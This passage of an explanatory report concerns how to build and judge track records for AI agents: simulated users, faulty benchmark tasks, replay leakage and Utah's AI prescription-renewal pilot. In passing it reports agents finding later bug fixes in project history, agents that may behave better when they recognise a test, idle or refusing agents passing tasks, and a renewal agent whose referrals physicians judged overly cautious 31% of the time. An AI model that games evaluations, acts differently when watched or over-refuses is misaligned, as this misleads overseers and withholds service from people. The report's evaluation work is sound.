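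Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find a similar limit using a different approach. They imagine a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because it has fewer hazardous situations. Under their cautious assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure can replace about 120 in summer. Beyond some point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether the winter record still applies. Their example changes only the season, but they hope to extend the method to software updates.

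Frequent updates can keep a record permanently short. Suppose an agent handles 300 trips a month and its developer updates it every month. If each update restarts the count, the record never exceeds 300 trips, and even a perfect run can't show that the failure rate is below 1%. If the developer instead multiplies all earlier trips by 0.2 at each update, the total approaches 300 + 60 + 12 + …, or 375. With a multiplier of 0.8, it would approach 1,500. A developer who wants a long record therefore has a reason to make fewer or smaller updates.

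**When to restart the count.** Zhao distinguishes changes to the service from changes in how people use it and in how assessors judge it, because each undermines a different part of the evidence. Applied to the travel agents, this suggests separate decisions for separate kinds of failure:

| Change | Treatment of earlier trips |
|---|---|
| New layout for confirmation emails | Keep at full weight |
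| New tool for booking hotels | Keep for missed flights; restart for hotel errors |
| New language model, same instructions and tools | Give partial weight if tests find similar choices; otherwise restart |
| New rule for layovers or new risk profile | Restart for missed flights, waiting times and costs |
| Higher spending limit | Restart for payment errors |
| End of checks by support staff | Restart for any errors the staff used to correct |
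| More travellers from small airports | Keep, but weight the trips to match the new mix |
| New definition of a missed flight | Keep, but rescore under the new definition |

The developer should set such rules before it sees the new version's results, or it will be tempted to keep the old record only when it is flattering. Some industries have stricter rules for engineers who rely on a product's past use. For the most demanding safety levels, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites recommendations of one million hours of operation, at least two years of experience and detailed documentation of even minor changes. Few AI agents would meet the two-year recommendation, because few keep the same configuration that long.

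### Situations and stakes outside the record

All of these calculations assume that the next trip resembles the recorded ones. As Zhao notes, more observations reduce sampling error but cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample. With 50,000 independent trips, the developer could estimate a 2% rate to within about 0.12 percentage points. But if those trips all took place in a year when no large airline went bankrupt and no volcano closed an airport, the record would contain no evidence about how the agent handles either event. The developer could not tell from it whether travellers would miss 5% of their flights in such a week or 50%.

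The same is true of stakes. Suppose every recorded trip cost less than €300, and a customer asks the agent to arrange a €9,000 honeymoon or get her to hospital for a transplant. The agent might take different risks when more is at stake, or the same risks when it should take fewer. Knowing how the agent works may justify a guess about which it will do, but the percentage from the cheap trips does not apply to these requests.

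A developer can define the conditions that the record covers and have the system check for them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) points to ISO 21448, a vehicle safety standard that emphasises detecting when a system has left the conditions it was designed for and switching to a safe fallback. For a travel agent, the fallback could be to hold the booking and ask the customer or a support worker to decide. Some cases outside these conditions are easy to detect, such as a price above €300 or an airport that appears nowhere in the record. Others, such as a booking with an airline that will stop flying next week, may look ordinary until it is too late.

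## Building a record in simulation

A developer may need 1,140 trips per agent to tell a 2% rate of missed flights from a 4% rate. It can wait for customers to take those trips or simulate them in software. Simulation is the only source of a long record for an agent that nobody has used yet, and after an update it can replace thousands of lost trips overnight. The value of a simulated record depends on how closely the simulated world and its customers match the real ones.

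### How a simulated test works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test that many researchers have since used, simulates two customer-service desks, one for an airline and one for an online shop. The airline has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 American cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent can read and change the database only through 13 tools, such as one that books a reservation. It also gets a policy document with the airline's rules. The software blocks some violations, such as paying with a card that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to follow other rules unaided, such as charging for the right number of bags.

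The simulated user is a language model that plays the customer, following a hidden instruction. In one of the shop's tasks, it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and "very brief".

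When the conversation ends, a program checks the result. The agent passes if the database is exactly as a correct solution would have left it and the agent's messages contain the required facts. In Mei Davis's case, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can word its messages in any way and look up any information. The check misses some misconduct. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass.

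Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one outcome would be correct, and revised it after trial runs until they saw no ambiguity left. This makes automatic marking possible, but it also means that attitudes to risk play no part, since a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one should leave the database in the same state. To compare the three travel agents, a developer would have to add random flight delays, queues and traffic jams, and then record what each trip cost the traveller. The simulated rate of missed flights would depend heavily on the probabilities the developer chose. If the developer set the chance of long delays too low, the simulation would overestimate the reliability of the risk-neutral agent most, because that agent leaves the least time to spare.

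### What simulation offers

Simulation lets the developer control the test conditions as well as run many tests. The developer can test all three agents on the same trip with the same delays, so that any difference in the results comes from the agents. The developer can also repeat a task many times to see whether an agent succeeds consistently, but repeating tasks provides much less information than running different ones. If the developer runs 50 tasks 20 times each, and results for the same task have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for grouped failures, the 1,000 conversations carry about as much information as 95 independent ones.

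A developer can also simulate rare events more often than they occur in reality. If severe storms affect 1% of trips, a real record of 3,000 trips will contain about 30 storm trips, but a developer can simulate 3,000 of them in an afternoon. Suppose the moderate agent's travellers miss 30% of their flights in storms and 1.7% otherwise. Weighting these rates by how often storms occur gives an overall rate of 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 1.7%, or about 2%.

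Simulation lets developers find an agent's errors without harming anyone. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a τ-bench run in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a simulated customer with a budget of $1,000. Another agent moved a simulated customer who had asked for the cheapest economy flight into business class.

### Simulated users and real people

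Customers are harder to simulate than databases. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, talking to an agent that used GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of participants each covered every task. The same agent then handled the same tasks with each of 31 language models playing the customer.

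The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on six kinds of similarity to people: its style, how it gave out information, how it handled questions and uncertainty, how it reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded with it, and how it rated the agent. The overall index is the average of the six. For a behaviour that occurs at rate M in the simulator and H in people, similarity is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

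GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the overall index, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The transcripts show what the simulators got wrong. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it had forgotten the order number. The conversation took GPT-4o three turns and the participant eight. In another task the agent opened the wrong reservation, and the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

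Such customers make an agent's work easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators, and it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, probably because those models struggled to follow the instructions. Simulated users also gave the agent higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall ratings by 18%.

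How readily simulated users volunteer information could matter a great deal for risky decisions. A traveller with a toddler needs longer to change planes, but she may not mention the child unless the agent asks. If simulated travellers always mention their children without being asked, an agent that never asks will look safer than it is. The error will probably be largest for the risk-neutral agent, since the cautious agent books long layovers that give the traveller enough time even when it doesn't know about the toddler.

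For a track record, a simulator's ability to reproduce the agent's success rate with real customers matters more than its ability to match their curt style. Zhou, Sun and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured how far the agent's success rate with each simulator differed from its rate with people. Among the 16 simulators in their main results, GPT-4o had the smallest average gap, 9.6 percentage points, although its style was among the least human. The gap for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 11.9 points. Even between two groups of people, the average gap was 8.1 points.

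In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also compared simulated users with people. They used only the shop's tasks and kept GPT-4o as the agent. Across all 115 tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes (0 to 5) in five runs with a simulated user, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

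The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50% of the time with the simulated user, a rate that resulted from how the researchers chose the tasks. The simulated rate was only about five points too high overall because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. At each level of simulated success, the gap averaged 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

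Luck may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the "0%" group probably had a true simulated rate above zero. The overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to explain this way.

Simulated users also represented some groups worse than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). These rates differed from the simulated rates by an average of 11.7 points for the Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for the AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. If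 a developer publishes one simulated success rate for everybody, it will be much less accurate for some customers than for others.

Both studies found that simulated users were about two or three times as polite as people, and that they made the agent look better on average. Only Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underrates an agent on the hardest tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues averaged the size of the gaps across levels of difficulty without giving their direction. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the largest gaps by telling simulated users to be less polite. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to improve GPT-5-mini's simulation by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

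The two human success rates, 63.6% and 45.2%, are not comparable, because the studies used different agents and tasks and treated careless participants differently. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played their part poorly. This removes people who only wanted the money, but it may also remove people who misread things, as real customers do, so 63.6% may be too high. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% and 40.0% of them respectively. An agent that copes badly with confused customers could therefore do well in simulation.

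In both studies people played customers with somebody else's wishes. Imitating a particular person's own choices seems harder still. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then built a simulated twin of each. The twins matched their humans well on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement, though if nearly everyone bought something, a twin that always bought would also score well. Only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. A simulated Kate might complete a booking as the real Kate would, but still be no guide to which itinerary she would want.

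### Testing the simulators

These comparisons with people are expensive, so other researchers have looked for cheaper ways to find faults in simulators. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checks whether a simulated user obeys its instructions, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving out information. It tests seven simulators on 375 tasks from a later version of τ-bench, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent.

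The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending only on which simulator played the customer. One poor simulator, GPT-5.4-mini, accounts for half of that spread, and without it the range is 72.0% to 79.6%. On the airline tasks, the success rate ranged from 64% to 92%, or from 80% to 92% without GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4o completed about 35% of the original airline tasks in 2024, so agents have improved by far more than the choice of simulator can explain.

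Simulated users broke their instructions in 24.4% of the conversations that counted as successes. Most often they gave away information too early. In one case the customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. Early disclosure changed success rates by only about four points on average, but it saved the agent about one tool call in successful conversations, so the agent got full credit for doing less of the work. When simulated users abandoned their goal, success rates fell by more than 50 points. A developer would notice that fault from the success rate but could easily miss early disclosure.

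The language model that judged the rules can miss failures. It found no fault in 23 of the 54 conversations in which a simulated user failed to take an action that the task required.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether measures of simulator quality can detect a bad simulator (*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, 2026). They introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early, favouring a particular agent or approving broken work. Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six of the faults, and some combined scores were higher for simulated users that approved broken work. Their own set detected all ten, but the test was lenient because they designed both the faults and the measures, and counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell reliably.

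They also tested the behavioural part of the index from the 451-person study. When every simulated user in a group had been told to approve broken work, the index ranked a sound group above the faulty one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a simulated customer will complain when it should.

Someone choosing among several agents mostly needs to know whether simulation ranks them correctly. The two comparisons with people can't show this, because each relied on one main agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues did examine rankings, using real sessions in which people had worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games. Of the six simulators they tested, the one that best reproduced the ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the users.

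### Faulty tasks

Even with a perfect simulated user, a test can score an agent wrongly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed their task, and the participants said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures. Many of the tasks were faulty. Some of the failing marks may still have been correct, because a participant might have been pleased with a refund that the policy forbade.

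Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of an audit by Cuadron and colleagues. Before learning of that audit, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did their own in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and counted 25 faulty tasks. In nine tasks the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, in eight the simulated user's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight there were errors in the database or the marking. Without these tasks, the average share that 13 agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

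*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from the later version, τ²-bench. A customer cancels two reservations and asks what her other upcoming flights cost. They cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly reports $708. The answer key lists $1,628, which includes flights she had asked to cancel, so the agent fails the task.

Kirgis and colleagues began their search for grading errors with tasks that almost every agent failed. This works well for finding correct work marked as wrong, but is poorly suited to finding wrong work marked as correct. *Veritas* (2026) found such undeserved passes by testing an agent that does nothing. On 23 of τ²-bench's airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged and the agent doesn't have to mention any particular fact, so the idle agent gets full marks, and a booking agent that refused every difficult customer would also do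 well.

Faulty tasks distort some metrics more than others. If an agent is rightly confident in an answer that the key marks as wrong, it will look overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, calibration improved for almost all the agents, but consistency did not. This makes sense, because an agent that always fails a task still counts as consistent.

Other benchmarks have had similar errors. Before the release of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which uses angry or anxious simulated customers, human reviewers checked all 580 tasks and found that 101 needed correction. A developer can catch many errors by having a person attempt each task, reading the transcripts of tasks that every agent fails, and checking that an agent can't pass by doing nothing.

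A task can also be correct but unrepresentative of real work. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 correct airline tasks in which the simulated user pressed for an exception to the rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar. Real customers soon learn to press for refunds, so an airline that chose between the models by overall score alone could make an expensive mistake.

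### Replaying the past

A developer can replay real trips instead of inventing them. The developer gives the agent last year's requests, along with the fares and forecasts available at the time. The delays that actually occurred then determine how each trip turns out, so the developer doesn't have to guess how often flights run late. Investors similarly test trading strategies on old share prices.

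When a language model is tested on past events, its training data may include the outcomes. If the data run to the end of 2025, a model asked to pick shares as of January 2024 may have been trained on thousands of articles about which companies did well over the next two years. It could pick the winners without any skill at forecasting, so its simulated returns would be a poor guide to what it would earn next year. American rules limit how investment advisers may advertise hypothetical returns, even those from strategies without this advantage. Similarly, an AI agent that books travel might avoid an airline in the week before a strike that nobody could have foreseen. This can happen without any attempt to cheat, and telling the model to ignore later events may not prevent it.

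Answers can also leak through an agent's tools. Kirgis and colleagues cite coding tests that rewind a software project to before a bug fix. Some agents looked through the project's stored history and found the later fix. Similarly, an agent with a web browser could look up last year's flight delays.

The safest replay uses events from after the model's training data ends, with tools that return only what was available at the time. The developer can also compare results from before and after that date. If an agent's travellers miss 1% of flights on the earlier trips and 3% on similar later ones, a likely explanation is that the model remembers the earlier events from training. Fixed benchmarks have the same problem once they are public. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it came out before τ-bench, so it could not have seen the tasks in training.

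A replay also assumes that the agent's choices would not have changed events. That is reasonable for one traveller, but if an agent rebooks 200 stranded passengers onto a flight with five free seats, the replay will show 195 arrivals that could not have happened. Large simulated stock purchases have the same flaw, because real ones would have raised the price.

Agents sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so a simulated record may show better conduct than customers will see. Developers have also sometimes failed to isolate their simulations from the real world, and then an agent's actions in a test can do real damage.

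### Correcting simulated rates with human data

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of the same tasks. A developer can use that smaller set to correct the simulated rate, with a method that survey statisticians call a difference estimator:

corrected rate = simulated rate on all requests + (human rate − simulated rate on the sampled requests).

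Suppose the moderate agent completes 90% of 5,000 simulated requests. The developer picks 200 of them at random and has people make the same requests to the same version of the agent. It completes 80% of them, compared with 86% of the same 200 in simulation. The simulation overstated the rate by six points, so the corrected rate for all 5,000 requests is 84%. The 80% rate would be too low on its own, because the sample happened to contain harder requests than average.

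To find the margin of error, the developer compares the two results for each of the n sampled requests. The difference is 1 if the agent succeeded only with the person, −1 if it succeeded only with the simulated user, and 0 if the results agree. With N simulated requests in total, the standard error is approximately

SE = √(variance of simulated results / N + variance of differences / n).

If the simulated and human results disagree on 28 of the 200 requests, the 95% margin of error is about 5.2 points, compared with 5.5 for the human results alone. The 5,000 simulated conversations therefore add about as much precision as 30 more human ones. If the results disagreed on only 14 requests, with the same six-point gap, the margin would be 3.7 points, and the simulation would add about as much precision as 260 more human conversations. A simulator is useful to the extent that simulated conversations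 succeed and fail on the same requests as human ones, even if its average is wrong.

Since simulators can be too harsh on hard tasks and too generous on moderate ones, the developer should correct each level of difficulty separately. Suppose it tests 100 requests at each level with people, and that these requests are typical of their level:

| Difficulty | Share of real requests | Simulated success | Success with people | Correction |
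|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 98% | 95% | −3 points |
| Moderate | 30% | 85% | 70% | −15 points |
| Hard | 10% | 40% | 50% | +10 points |

Weighted by the mix of real requests, the simulated rate is 88.3% and the corrected rate is 83.0%. A plain average of the three corrections would have subtracted only 2.7 points, giving 85.6%. The developer should sort the requests by difficulty using separate simulated runs. Otherwise, bad luck in a few runs will make some requests look harder than they are.

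The people in the sample should resemble the agent's customers in age, dialect and experience, and the developer should report large differences between groups. If the developer uses human conversations to improve the simulated user, it needs new ones for the correction. Each of the three travel agents also needs a separate correction, because a simulated user that mentions every toddler may overstate the performance of the risk-neutral agent more than that of the cautious one. Each new version of an agent or the simulated user requires a new human sample.

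Conversations with real people can't correct every error in a simulation. Whether a traveller misses her flight depends on delays as well as on what she told the agent, and people acting out a booking don't experience delays. The developer has to check its simulated delays against airlines' actual ones. A small sample of conversations is also too small to measure rare failures. If 200 people talk to the agent and it never makes an unauthorised purchase, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below 1.5%. That isn't precise enough to confirm or correct a simulated rate of one in 1,000.

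## Building a record with trial users

Trial users are real people who use an agent before its general release. They take the trips it books, so the agent's record includes queues, delays and missed flights. But its mistakes now affect people, so a careful developer has a person check every decision at first and gradually removes the checks as the record grows.

### Four stages of supervision

A developer can withdraw the checks in four stages, each of which produces a different kind of record. For a travel agent they might look like this:

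| Stage | What happens | What the developer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes | A human adviser books the trip, and the agent's suggestion goes into a log | How often the agent would have made the same choice |
| Agent acts after approval | The agent prepares a booking, and the adviser approves or blocks it | Approval rate, reasons for refusals, outcomes of approved bookings |
| Agent acts with later review | The agent books at once, and the adviser checks every booking within a day | Outcomes of the agent's own choices, except those the adviser corrects in time |
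| Agent acts with spot checks | The agent books at once, and the adviser checks a random 5% | Outcomes and complaints over many trips, plus an estimated error rate |

When the agent only proposes, the record contains the results of the adviser's choices. The developer can see that the risk-neutral agent would have picked a 50-minute connection, but no traveller attempted that connection.

Requiring approval also distorts the record, though less obviously. If a cautious adviser blocks every short connection, the risk-neutral agent's completed trips will look much like the cautious agent's. The developer might then publish a low rate of missed flights for an agent whose travelers would miss many more if it booked without approval.

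Later review removes most of this distortion, but travellers pay for any mistake the adviser finds too late, so this stage suits refundable tickets better than non-refundable ones.

Spot checks take little enough work to continue indefinitely, but they easily miss rare errors. If the agent makes ten serious errors in 10,000 bookings and the adviser checks a random 5%, she has a 60% chance of seeing none of them. The developer therefore has to learn about such errors mainly from outcomes and complaints.

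### Utah's prescription agent

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot that follows the last three of these stages. The health company Doctronic runs an AI agent that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, a task the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular rules so that companies can test products under supervision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions.

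A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of what pharmacies have dispensed, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and it works from a list of about 190 drugs.

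Accounts of the review thresholds differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The contract settles the matter. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the threshold is 250 patients in total:

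| Phase | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Physicians review every decision before the prescription reaches a pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Physicians review every decision afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month |

(In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, phase two consists of checking a 10% sample. The agreement requires a review of every decision.)

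The drug list has at least nine classes, so a threshold for each class would have required reviewing more than 2,000 prescriptions before the agent acted alone. With a single threshold, some classes may have almost no record. If ten of the first 250 patients take blood thinners and all ten renewals go well, the failure rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%.

Reaching 250 patients is also not enough to move to the next phase, because state officials have said that Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety. The agreement's metrics for phase one are the share of requests the agent approves, how often physicians agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and phase three adds satisfaction and speed. But the agreement sets no passing mark for any of these, so the office has to decide what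 is good enough after seeing the results.

Doctronic's monthly report to the office has to state how many requests the agent accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It also has to describe trends Doctronic's physicians have noticed, include excerpts from a random sample of cases, and disclose complaints and any harm to patients "of which Participant becomes aware".

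### The first results

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first reviewing physician affirmed 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Per 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

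| Agent's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Appropriate | 655 |
| Renew | More information needed | 65 |
| Refer to a physician | Appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

By the physicians' standards, the agent was therefore too cautious somewhat more often than too quick to renew. The state welcomed this in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would change the agent's risk attitude, and the extra approvals would be in more doubtful cases, which it doesn't approve now. The 91% figure would then describe an earlier version that approved easier cases.

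Some accounts give a higher rate of agreement, 97%, which comes from the state's own data sheet. Fierce Healthcare describes the sheet in detail. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, given what the agent had gathered. So the second physician sided with the agent in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

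The second review could only raise the approval rate, because no second physician saw the 91% of renewals that the first had approved. A second physician might have objected to some of those. Suppose the second physicians were exactly as demanding as the first and would also have wanted more information on 9% of all the recommended renewals. Both physicians questioned 3%, so the second would have questioned another 6% that the first approved. Out of 100 recommended renewals, 85 would then have satisfied both physicians, 12 only one, and three neither. The headline figure could therefore be 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether it counts renewals approved by both physicians, by the first, or by at least one.

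On this assumption, two physicians would agree with each other 88% of the time, close to their 91% agreement with the agent. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, similarly reports that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. These results are encouraging, but they also suggest that a single physician's opinion is a rather inconsistent standard.

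No better figures seem to have appeared since. In July 2026, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians still reviewed every renewal, but that the company expected to move to full automation soon. In October, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, still gave the May percentages and said a physician's approval was compulsory.

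### Calls to stop the pilot

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating physicians, learned of the agreement only after the system had gone live. In a letter of 20 April, the board called on the state to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that each renewal is an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the medicine still works, rather than a routine administrative task. Without that reassessment, patients may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

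The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the usual standard of care. Officials added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the agent had to ask the questions a physician would ask, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. They also invited the board to review the rates of agreement and referral. The two sides later formed a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

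This reply defends phase one well, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to later phases, in which patients would receive medicines before a physician reviewed their case, or without any physician review. The rates of agreement that the officials offered to share are meant to justify moving to those phases.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, challenged that justification in June. It argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the agent is safe to use independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence from representative patients, including evidence on whether the agent misses important problems or serves some groups worse. It also asked for a system for reporting harm and near misses, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until both were in place.

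### Agreement with a reviewer is not a patient outcome

The reviewing physicians judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention that her kidneys are failing, the agent and the physician may well agree on a renewal that harms her.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges this gap in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which lists information that a patient's full health record may contain but a pharmacy database does not: laboratory results, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital note that a doctor has stopped the medicine. In that last case, the database may still show the prescription as active. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but it did not make either compulsory.

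Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommended renewals would harm the patient, and for 15 of them the danger appears only in laboratory results that nobody has requested. A perfect reviewer who sees only the agent's notes will object to the other five. The reviewer will agree with the agent on 99.5% of renewals, yet three-quarters of the harmful ones will go ahead.

Disagreement can mislead as well. Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its system with physicians in 500 urgent-care cases. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, but the leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. When experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses, they judged the system's performance superior in 36.1% of them. To count every mismatch as an error would therefore have made the system look worse than it was. (Both of Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors, and urgent care is a different task from renewing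 prescriptions.)

A reviewer who sees only one renewal will miss some effects. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. A reviewer could correctly approve blood-pressure tablets four times in a row while nobody discovers that the patient has developed diabetes. The rate of agreement between the agent and physicians also doesn't measure the possible benefits of easier renewals. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed, and easier renewals might prevent some of them.

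The pilot launched with a promise to track adherence, safety, cost and access to care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months in, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Checking safety first makes sense, but under this schedule the decision to stop reviewing prescriptions in advance will rest mostly on agreement.

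The office also reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a patient hospitalized with a bleeding ulcer may not connect it with a prescription renewal, and the hospital has no particular reason to tell Doctronic.

The office's best defence is that ordinary renewals are imperfect too. Doctors who cover for a colleague often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can already issue some emergency refills without a prescriber's permission. It is fair to compare the pilot with renewals as they happen rather than with an ideal consultation. However, the office concedes that emergency doctors can examine patients, that local pharmacists may remember them, and that long-term records matter most in the chronic conditions the pilot covers. Nobody can tell how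 these advantages and drawbacks balance out without comparing patient outcomes in each system.

For the most dangerous drugs, the state has relied on expert knowledge instead of the record. Pharmacologists could identify the risks of these drugs without waiting for results from a few hundred patients. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed removing flecainide, a medicine for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For blood thinners, it proposed set questions about bleeding before each renewal and a physician visit after about 90 days. The state later reported in slides that one drug had come off the list.

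### Reviewers who work for the developer

Doctronic's own physicians made the published judgements. They may have been conscientious, but their employer benefits if they agree with the agent. Objecting also takes a reviewer more time than approving, because she has to explain what is missing. Under the agreement, the state won't discipline the company's clinicians just for serving as the named prescriber for the agent's renewals, which removes part of the usual professional risk of letting a poor prescription through.

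The American College of Physicians raises a related concern about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. This bias would affect independent physicians too. A reviewer who first reads "renewal appropriate" may look for reasons to agree, and after approving 50 sound renewals she may read the next one less carefully.

A developer can measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding invented cases with known errors to the queue. Suppose that reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors and also find six real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the agent has probably made around ten in total. The developer should add invented cases only where no patient is waiting for a decision.

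The state has started an independent evaluation and separately arranged for a third party to validate the reported data. The third party can confirm that Doctronic's physicians approved 91% of the recommended renewals, but not whether those approvals were correct. To determine that, physicians with no stake in the company would have to judge a sample of the cases again.

### What human intervention hides

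During phase one, a physician who is worried about a renewal can ask for a blood test before the patient gets any tablets. This protects the patient, but nobody finds out what would have happened if the agent had acted alone, so the record of patient outcomes in phase one reflects the agent and the physician together.

Doctronic preserves part of the missing information by recording the agent's recommendation separately from the physician's decision. The outcomes of blocked renewals are still unknown, and even a small share of blocked cases leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose that physicians block 9% of the renewals and that 0.1% of the approved ones harm the patient. If h is the share of blocked renewals that would have caused harm, the rate for the agent acting alone is

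0.91 × 0.1% + 0.09 × h.

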